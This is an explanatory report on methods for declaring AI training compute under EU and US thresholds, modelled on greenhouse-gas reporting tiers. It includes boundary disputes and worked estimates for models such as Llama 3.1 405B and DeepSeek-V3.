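# Tiered Methods and Conservative Defaults for Declaring AI Training Compute

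## Compute declarations and the greenhouse gas tiers they would copy

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a four followed by 25 zeros.

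Some laws impose duties when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. Developers must therefore calculate the compute they used and, if it is high enough, declare it to a regulator. The developer or state that submits the figure is called the declarant. The laws give little guidance on the calculation, and developers differ greatly in what they have measured. One proposal is to copy the way countries report greenhouse gases, with a simple method for declarants with little data and more demanding methods for those with more. No law or treaty in force uses the whole scheme.

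### Why legislators count operations

Regulators cannot examine every AI model closely, so they need an easy way to find the few that deserve it. Training compute is a fair guide. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors, along a fairly smooth curve called a scaling law, and they tend to be more capable, although particular abilities can appear in jumps. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it roughly without seeing the model. Crossing a high threshold also costs millions of dollars, which keeps most university groups and small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no other metric currently works better for this purpose.

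Training compute is still an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Many newer models also do extra computation while answering a question, which a training total doesn't count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened for such reasons. They would still keep the thresholds to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. The evidence supports this modest use better than it would support treating compute as a measure of danger.

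### The thresholds in late 2026

The first compute threshold to take effect was in a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked when he returned to office. The thresholds that now matter are in EU law and US state laws.

The EU's main compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds that number. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the threshold remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a kind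 of secondary legislation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines became possible on 2 August 2026.

A lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has weaker standing because it comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers. It helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model above 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally qualifies. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not, but an unusually versatile model qualifies even below the threshold. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act as the guidelines interpret it.

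California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's main threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is not yet in force, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives its start date as 1 January 2027.

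These provisions set a number and, to varying degrees, specify what counts towards it (the EU has the longest list), but they do not set a method of calculation. No technical standard provides one either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Two basic formulas

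The Commission's guidelines do describe two ways to make an estimate. One starts from the hardware:

**training compute = chips × time × peak throughput × utilisation**

A chip's peak throughput is the most operations it can perform per second, according to its maker. It depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers typically double the speed.

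Utilisation is the number of operations performed divided by the number possible at peak throughput over the same time. In practice it is always well below 100 percent, because chips have to wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training between 20 and 60 percent.

One of the Commission's worked examples is an image generator whose documentation reports 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumed a peak throughput of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and utilisation of 50 percent. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

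200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The other formula leaves the hardware out and counts the work that the model itself requires:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text (or other data) on which it trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the Commission gets 6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

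For models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, this shortcut must count only the active ones. It also leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require. The error is often small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the shortcut's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 percent. They also report that the hardware formula and the parameter formula usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when an outsider has to guess some inputs.

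### How countries report greenhouse gases

Countries face a similar problem when they report their emissions under the UN climate convention. Some have meters in power station chimneys, and others have little beyond national fuel statistics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, writes the methods for all of them. In a primer on its 2006 guidelines, the IPCC (2008) gives the basic equation:

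**emissions = activity data × emission factor**

Activity data record how much of something people did, such as the tonnes of fuel they burned. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit releases. The IPCC usually offers three tiers of method. Any country should be able to use Tier 1, which multiplies readily available statistics by the IPCC's default factors. Tier 2 requires information specific to the country, such as its own emission factors. Tier 3 is the most demanding and usually involves detailed modelling, or measurements at individual plants.

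Suppose a country burns 100,000 tonnes of coal in a year (the numbers are illustrative). If the default factor is 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, its Tier 1 estimate is 240,000 tonnes. Its laboratories then test the coal it burns and find a factor of 2.2, so the Tier 2 estimate is 220,000 tonnes. Finally, the power stations install monitors in their chimneys, and the readings add up to 226,000 tonnes. The default was too high in this case, but if the coal had been rich enough in carbon, the default would have been too low and the better methods would have raised the country's estimate.

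The IPCC considers it good practice for countries to use a higher tier for "key categories", the sources that contribute most to the national total, its trend or its uncertainty, unless the cost is prohibitive. A country with no earlier inventory can use quick Tier 1 estimates to identify them. Tier 1 therefore also serves as a screening tool, much as a compute threshold does for AI models.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

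The activity data for a training run are its chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip in use or reserved for one hour. Peak throughput times utilisation, converted to operations per chip-hour, corresponds to the emission factor. For the Commission's image generator, the factor is 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or 5.4 × 10^17 operations per chip-hour, and multiplying it by 200,000 chip-hours gives the same total as before. In both compute and climate reporting, a default factor is a value that the rules set and a declarant uses in place of its own measurement.

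Factors for compute are less stable than factors for coal. Utilisation corresponds roughly to the share of a fuel's carbon that becomes carbon dioxide when it burns. That share is close to one in a decent furnace, whoever runs it. But on the range Erben and colleagues give, two developers training on identical chips for the same number of hours could differ threefold in the operations they perform, depending on their software and engineers, so no single default can be close to right for both.

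The more serious difference is the direction of the error. A conservative figure is chosen so that any error falls on the cautious side, which for a threshold means too high. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its guidelines aim at inventories with "neither over- nor under-estimates so far as can be judged" and contain no method for conservative estimates. This applies even to the defaults, which are used by the countries with the least data.

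Conservativeness entered climate policy later, through accounting rules that used the inventories to decide whether countries had kept their promises. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for developed countries, had a procedure for adjusting a country's estimate when expert reviewers did not agree with it. The adjusted figure had to be conservative so that it would not underestimate the country's emissions. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism, which gave credits for projects that cut emissions in developing countries, applied the same principle to a project's baseline, the emissions expected without the project. A baseline was conservative if it did not exaggerate the project's emission cuts.

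The full-utilisation default, which treats every chip as running at 100 percent of peak throughput, belongs with these accounting rules. It gives an upper bound on training compute if the declarant includes every chip-hour and uses the peak for the right number format. An IPCC-style default would instead estimate the utilisation of an ordinary training run. The 50 percent that the Commission assumed for the image generator is much closer to that. Assuming full utilisation would double the estimate for the same model to 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

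A conservative default can still be justified for compute declarations. A greenhouse gas inventory adds up many estimates, so overestimates can offset underestimates, but a compute declaration compares a single estimate with a threshold. Even a modest underestimate can exempt a model from the requirements altogether. Supporters of a deliberately high default therefore have to justify it by the threshold's purpose, and they cannot cite the IPCC as authority for it.

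Kyoto also shows that whether a high or low estimate is cautious depends on how the number is used. Reviewers wanted high estimates of current emissions but low estimates for the base year, from which a country measured its cuts. The EU's rules on modified models create the same problem for compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute. A high declaration is cautious for the 10^25 threshold, but if the original developer declared twice its true total, the one-third mark would also double, and some modifiers who should be covered would not be.

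### The three compute tiers and their legal standing

The scheme for compute keeps the IPCC's numbering.

| | How the declarant reaches its figure | IPCC counterpart | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | Chip-hours × peak throughput × a default factor, set at 100 percent utilisation in the strictest version | International default factors, though the IPCC's aim at accuracy | Proposal |
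| **Tier 2** | An estimate from the developer's own model details or tested utilisation | National factors | Non-binding EU guidelines accept such estimates; the tier itself is an analogy |
| **Tier 3** | Operations measured throughout training, with audited logs | Detailed models or measurement | Proposal |

The binding law consists of the thresholds in the AI Act and the state statutes, and the duties that follow from them. The Commission lets providers choose their estimation method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. It also expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. Tier 2 most closely matches this approach. A developer that multiplies its parameter and token counts, or uses its expected utilisation in the hardware formula, is already doing what Tier 2 would require. The tiered scheme adds a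 ranking, extrapolated from the climate rules, that places such estimates above defaults and below measurements.

A full-utilisation default is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 30 percent margin. If a provider declares at 100 percent utilisation, its actual compute is within 30 percent of the reported figure only if its chips ran at 70 percent or more, which is above the whole range that Erben and colleagues describe. The Commission would probably not pursue a developer for taking on duties it could have avoided. But the guidelines ask for a best estimate and offer no default to developers who cannot make one, so a Tier 1 on the strict model would need new rules.

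Expert advice comes closer to a conservative default in one narrow case. When the same chips work in several number formats at once and the logs can't be used to separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak throughput of the smallest format. They accept that this may overstate the total, because the purpose is to catch risky models.

Their study also covers much of what Tier 3 would need. It favours hardware-based measurement for regulation, supported by utilisation records for the whole training run, and suggests that regulators accept averages, since logs from 100,000 individual chips would be unmanageable. It adds that the result would still be an approximation, because software settings and chip design affect the count. The AI Act already requires most providers to keep technical documentation on their computational resources and show it to the EU's AI Office on request.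 An auditor could start from that documentation, but the Commission's guidelines do not require audited logs of operations. They also lack a rule for deciding which developers may estimate and which must measure, comparable to the key-category rule or the US rules that let some small power plants use defaults.

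## Decide what is counted before choosing a tier

A large AI project involves much more computing than the training run that produces the final model. Developers also run small experiments, train versions they later abandon, use existing models to write training data, and test the result. A declaration therefore needs a boundary that defines which of this work counts. The tiers specify only how to measure compute, so the boundary has to be set separately. If a Tier 1 declaration covers everything a company's chips did and a Tier 3 declaration covers only the final run, the totals will differ partly because of the default factor and partly because of the extra work. A regulator who sees only the totals can't tell how much each contributes.

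### The Commission's boundary

The most detailed official account of what counts as training compute is in Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines, which define it in two ways. For the 10^25 threshold, developers count the cumulative compute used to train the model. For models without systemic risk, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The same model can therefore have a lower total for the 10^23 threshold than for the 10^25 one.

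The cumulative definition comes from recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the AI Act. It lists pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a broad mass of data), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to pick the ten. A developer that merges existing models, or starts from their weights, also counts the compute used to train them.

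Developers may leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since they may be unable to tell it from other public data
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which diagnose a model without improving it
- exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, which help only through the lessons people learn from them
- the training of parent models used in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, often called the teacher
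- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputation of activations, a way of saving memory

The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the parent and auxiliary models. It warns that the list may change as technology evolves, and it can amend or withdraw the guidelines.

There is no good evidence that the European Commission revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in 2026. A law firm's client note, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The July date is probably wrong by a year, because in May 2026 the Commission's download page still gave the date as 18 July 2025 and showed no revision. The April date may be that of formal adoption, since according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's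 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the July 2025 text was a draft that the Commission would adopt once it had been translated into all EU languages. A declarant should still download the current text before filing and name the version it used.

### Three other boundaries

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by large AI developers, treats training compute as a proxy for what the finished model can do, so its *Issue Brief* of May 2024 excludes operations that add nothing to the final model. Erben and colleagues similarly would count work if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

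Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry more about gaming. Three of their seven principles cover what to count: include everything the developer spends on the project, leave out open resources that others provide for free, and leave out work done only to reduce risks to society. The other four are to allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports that an auditor can check, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

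| Work | Commission, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, with discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse it | No specific rule | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out | No specific rule | Count, unless others released it openly |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
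| Recomputation | Leave out | No specific rule | Leave out | Count |
| Training done only for safety | Count | Count | No specific rule | Leave out, with a justification |

### The dispute over synthetic data

Erben and colleagues compare reusable synthetic data to an ordinary dataset, since a developer can store it, sell it or train several models on it, and nobody counts the effort that went into writing human text. They also doubt that anyone could reliably count the compute used to generate synthetic data. An auditor may not be able to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model wrote them. The compute behind each sample kept also depends on how many the developer rejected, which could be nine out of ten or 99 out of 100. Finally, they do not want the rules to treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it.

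They would still count the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 540 times the 10^11 or so used to train on it. They include the search because the moves reflected the system's ability at that point in training and would have been much less useful for training another system.

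This test is workable, but it fits the AI Act poorly. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation with no exception for reusable data, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. For a declaration under the Act, it is safer to follow the Commission's boundary.

As worded, the Commission's exemption for public data would let a developer generate a dataset, publish it and then leave out the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues foresee this problem with open resources in general. They suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within the previous six months.

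### Teachers, discarded runs and recomputation

Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model, because a developer could otherwise move most of a project's compute into the teacher and declare only the smaller amount used to train the student. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. The choice of what to count can therefore lower the reported total, but the size of the reduction in this case is unknown because DeepSeek had not published R1's development costs.

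Erben and colleagues make a reasonable case for leaving out the teacher's training compute and counting only the compute used to run the teacher while the student learns from it. They point out that nobody knows how to convert a teacher's training compute into a share of the student's abilities. One teacher can also serve many students, and its full total would be counted again for each one. Their approach seems a fair compromise for a teacher that already existed, but it leaves out the compute used to train a teacher specially for the project.

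Merged models raise a similar question. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model, the Commission's rule gives a total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that combining models mostly pools their existing abilities. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

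The Frontier Model Forum reasons that the final model does not explicitly contain any information from discarded versions. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several candidates and release the best, which makes the rejected ones part of the process. Their argument is strongest when the candidates are full-sized. Choosing the best of five models improves the product much as choosing the best ten of 100 samples improves a dataset, and the Commission counts all 100 samples. The Commission exempts research that helps only through what people learn from it, but it is unclear whether a rejected candidate would qualify.

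The Forum has the better case on recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results, or activations, from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from the usual six operations per parameter per token to about eight, an increase of a third. Casper and colleagues would include these extra operations because the hardware performs them. But then two developers could train identical models, and one could declare a third more compute than the other only because it had less memory.

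Casper and colleagues want to exempt safety work so that developers are not penalised for, say, training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues oppose this because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission exempts safety testing but counts any training that updates the parameters, whatever its purpose.

### What chip-hours can and cannot separate

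A developer using Tier 2 can usually apply any of these boundaries, because it calculates each stage of training separately and can leave a stage out. Tier 1 is much less flexible, because chip-hour records don't show what a chip was working on. Even with utilisation records, a developer cannot divide a chip's work between two processes running at once, according to Erben and colleagues. To subtract excluded work, the developer would have to run it on separate chips, or at least at separately recorded times. Erben and colleagues warn that using separate hardware may slow the project down by adding communication between machines, and they advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. Recomputation can't be separated even in this way, because it happens inside each training step. It also causes a problem for Tier 3 because of how it appears in more detailed logs.

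The Frontier Model Forum has the same problem. It wants to leave out recomputation and discarded versions, but it accepts as a valid first check a rough estimate of chip-days multiplied by peak operations, which is nearly Tier 1. That estimate includes the recomputation, as well as any discarded versions that ran on the same chips.

Including excluded work makes a declaration too high, which is the cautious direction for a threshold. A declaration can be too low when work that should be counted runs on somebody else's chips. If a developer buys private synthetic data, or generates it by querying another company's model through an API (an interface that lets one program use another), the Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate the data, but that compute is missing from the developer's chip-hours. Treating every chip as fully used therefore gives an upper bound only if there is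 no such outside work or the developer adds it separately.

### The same project under two boundaries

Take an invented project that uses no recomputation. The amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's main threshold is 10.

| Work | Commission | Erben and colleagues | On the developer's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the final model | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data in-house | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
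| Similar data bought from another company | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **10.5** | **8** | **12** |

The model is above the threshold on the Commission's boundary and below it on the other, even though every operation was measured perfectly. If the developer uses Tier 1 with the full-utilisation default and its chips actually ran at 40 percent, it declares 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30 units. The overstatement factor, which is declared compute divided by actual compute, is then 30 ÷ 10.5, or about 2.9, on the Commission's boundary. The utilisation default accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the mismatch in what is counted for another 1.14. The overstatement factor is 3.75 on the boundary that Erben and colleagues prefer.

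Purchased data can reverse the result. Suppose another developer buys 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic text and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them once. Training takes 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^12, or 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The seller generated the text with a model of 300 billion parameters and kept one sample in ten, so it produced 30 trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this took:

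2 × 3 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission's total is therefore about 1.9 × 10^25, well above the threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, Tier 1 gives only 1.35 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the Commission's figure, so the supposedly conservative default puts a model that the rules cover below the threshold, though such a small model may not belong among the most advanced.

A Tier 1 declaration under the Commission's boundary therefore needs a separate entry for outside work, even though the buyer may not know the size of the seller's model or how many samples it rejected. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, allowed reasonable estimates in such cases as long as developers documented their method. The final annex has no special rule for purchased data, only the general 30 percent margin. Casper and colleagues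 suggest estimating the compute from context and the market price of computing. Their separate cost threshold would provide a further check, because an auditor can establish what a developer paid for data even when nobody outside the seller knows how much compute went into it.

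## Tier 1: multiply chip-hours by peak throughput

Once a declarant knows which work to count, a Tier 1 declaration needs only three inputs: the chips, the hours they ran and the peak throughput that their maker specifies. The calculation is the Commission's hardware formula with utilisation fixed at 100 percent, repeated for each type of chip:

**declared compute = sum of (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak throughput)**

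Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, also multiplies chip-hours by peak throughput in its methods page, *Estimation*. It then multiplies the result by a utilisation rate, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Tier 1 avoids the guess by assuming the highest possible utilisation, although a rule could set a lower value.

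### Listing the chips

Each type of chip needs its own line, with the exact version. The H100, for example, comes in an SXM version, which sits on a purpose-built server board, and a PCIe version, which fits an ordinary expansion slot. According to Nvidia's datasheet, the SXM version is about 31 percent faster in the number formats that matter for training.

Separate lines also prevent an averaging mistake. For mixed hardware, the Commission uses an average peak weighted by the number of chips of each type, which works only while all the chips run for the same length of time. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 H100s for 3,000 hours and 1,000 A100s for 1,000 hours, with peaks of 989 and 300 trillion FLOP per second. The average peak is 644.5 trillion, and multiplying it by all 4 million chip-hours gives 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But the H100s alone account for 1.07 × 10^25, and adding the A100s brings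 the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU's main threshold. The Commission avoids the error by splitting the run into periods in which the number of chips is constant. If the developer already has the hours for each type, adding up separate lines is easier.

Listing chips by type will get harder as designs diverge. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites examples such as Cerebras, whose chip takes up a whole silicon wafer, and Taalas, which hard-wires particular model architectures into its chips. It argues that FLOP per second is becoming an inconsistent unit for comparing such different designs. A regulator that expects declarations covering unusual chips may have to publish its own peak throughput figure for each one.

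### Establishing the hours

The hours can be reserved or active. Reserved hours run from when a developer gets a chip until it gives the chip back, and invoices usually show them. Active hours cover only the time the chip spent on the training job. *Pythia* (2023), a paper on a family of language models built for research, calculates active hours by multiplying the time per training step by the number of steps and the number of chips. This method leaves out time between steps, such as a restart after a failure.

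Active hours suffice for Tier 1 if the developer can show from logs that the chips did no other work that counts toward the total. Without such logs, reserved hours are safer, because a chip can't add to the total before the developer receives it or after the developer returns it. Using reserved hours raises the declared figure even further, since the formula treats idle time as work at full speed.

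A developer should also state which runs its hours cover, whichever kind of hours it uses. Pythia's table adds up to 136,070 A100 hours for one model in each of eight sizes. The whole project took 544,280, four times as many, because the developers trained two versions of every model and then had to train them all again. A threshold applies to a single model, so the relevant figure for one version of the largest model is 72,300 hours, or 144,600 if the rules count the discarded first attempt.

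On a very large cluster, a declarant could multiply the total running time by the average number of chips taking part, since Erben and colleagues would accept averages. Developers who rent chips must include every provider and account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies estimate each customer's compute use, warns that a customer could start a training run with one provider and continue it with another, so each provider's records would show only part of the total.

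### Choosing the peak

The peak depends on the number format and on whether the maker's figure assumes sparsity. Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero if half of the model's parameters, in a fixed pattern, are zero. These are the H100's peaks in trillions of FLOP per second:

| Format | SXM, with sparsity | SXM, without | PCIe, with sparsity | PCIe, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
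| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989 | 1,513 | 756 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 3,026 | 1,513 |

Nvidia's datasheet lists the higher figures, which assume sparsity, and marks them with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a guide for users of its computing cluster, explains that the figures without sparsity are half as high. The lower figures are the right ones for ordinary training. Nvidia uses them in its instructions for benchmarking Llama 3.1 405B, and the Commission used 989 trillion operations per second in its worked example on H100s.

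The number 1,979 appears twice in the table, once as the 16-bit peak with sparsity and once as the 8-bit peak without it. A declaration that gives only the number is ambiguous, so the declarant should also state the format and whether sparsity is included.

For a model trained with the sparsity feature, Erben and colleagues would use the higher figure. This seems unnecessary because they count only operations on non-zero parameters, and the doubled figure includes multiplications that the chip skips. A declarant in doubt can still use the higher figure to be cautious.

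Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition together, and makers typically count the pair as two operations, as Epoch AI does. If a maker counts each pair as one operation, the declarant has to double the peak throughput given in the specification.

Missing records can matter a lot at this step. MedBERT was trained for a week on a single Nvidia V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. According to Epoch AI, these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

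### Multiplying and adding up

At its 16-bit peak without sparsity, an H100 SXM performs 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14, or about 3.56 × 10^18, operations in an hour. Dividing a threshold by this number converts it into chip-hours, so a developer can see from its invoices roughly where it stands:

| Threshold | H100 hours at the 16-bit peak | H100 hours at the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 28,000 | 14,000 |
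| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | 14 million |

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered dangerous material out of a model's training data, reports a small, well-measured training run. The run took about 15,632 H100 hours, or five days on 128 chips, so Tier 1 gives 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Measured throughput averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second per chip, 56 percent of the peak, so the actual total was about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP and Tier 1 overstates it by a factor of 1.8. Both totals are below the lowest EU threshold.

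The researchers also cite an engineering handbook's estimate that an H100 can achieve at most 794.5 trillion FLOP per second in matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. If that is right, even perfect software would reach only about 80 percent of the official peak, and the full-utilisation default would overstate the most efficient developer's compute by about a quarter.

### Llama 3.1 405B

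Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, as Microsoft's Azure service reproduces it, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. The technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports utilisation for 16-bit training, so the 16-bit peak applies:

30,840,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The paper gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so Tier 1 overstates the compute by a factor of 2.9. The default alone puts the model over the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. The model is above the EU's main threshold of 10^25 either way.

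Most of the excess arises because the chips ran below their peak throughput, at 38 to 43 percent of it depending on the stage of training, as Meta's engineers report. But dividing the budget by the Tier 1 figure gives only 35 percent, or 37 percent with the more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 from Erben and colleagues. The gap probably comes from time lost to interruptions, or from later training stages that the budget doesn't cover. The model card defines its figure as the total chip time required for training, which fits either explanation. Recomputation probably explains little of the gap, because Meta saved enough memory elsewhere to train on sequences of 8,000 tokens without it.

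The same model card lists 7.0 million chip-hours for the 70B model, which gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP under Tier 1. The 405B model's compute budget implies that it trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. If the 70B model trained on as many, the parameter formula gives only 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. In that case, the Tier 1 default overstates the 70B model's compute by a factor of 3.8 and pushes it over the EU threshold.

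### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, the H800 has slower 64-bit calculation and slower links between chips than the H100. Neither difference affects peak 16-bit or 8-bit throughput, so the H100's figures apply.

The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million. With the 16-bit peak, Tier 1 gives:

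2,788,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

With the 8-bit peak, it gives:

2,788,000 × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The number format therefore determines whether the model falls above or below 10^25 operations under Tier 1. The actual compute was well below the threshold. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a figure of 250 billion operations per token, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24.

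Even the 16-bit result is less than 1 percent below the threshold. Another 21,000 chip-hours, about ten hours on the whole cluster, would take it over, so counting reserved hours instead of active hours could also change the outcome. DeepSeek probably reported active hours, because its pre-training figure is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours it gives per trillion tokens. If the company had reserved the cluster for 60 days and declared all that time, the total would be 2.95 million chip-hours and the 16-bit result would be 1.05 × 10^25.

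### Runs that mix number formats

DeepSeek used both formats. The large matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers, which make up most of the computation, took 8-bit numbers as inputs. DeepSeek kept more sensitive parts in 16 or 32 bits, including attention (the step that relates tokens to one another) and the output layer. The 8-bit multiplications also produced results in 16 or 32 bits. An auditor who looked only at the results could choose the wrong peak throughput, because speed depends on the format of the inputs.

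Chip-hours don't show how long a chip spent in each number format. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak throughput of the smallest format used, and give the example of a chip that trains one model in 16 bits while it runs another in 8. For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives a declaration of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the parameter estimate. A declarant with no record of its formats would have to use the peak for the smallest format the chip supports.

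A developer can't reduce the 8-bit figure by arguing that 8-bit operations are worth less. The Commission's guidelines and Epoch AI both count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues agree, because precision makes only a marginal difference to the capabilities of models trained with the same number of operations. They are supported by DeepSeek's trial runs of about a trillion tokens on two smaller models, where the training error with 8-bit numbers stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

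A rule meant to guarantee an upper bound has to use the 8-bit peak. The 16-bit peak is half as high, so it gives too low a figure only if a run achieves more than 50 percent of the 8-bit peak. But a developer using Tier 1 may not know its utilisation, and the typical range that Erben and colleagues give goes up to 60 percent. The 16-bit peak would have been high enough for DeepSeek-V3, which achieved less than 20 percent of the 8-bit peak.

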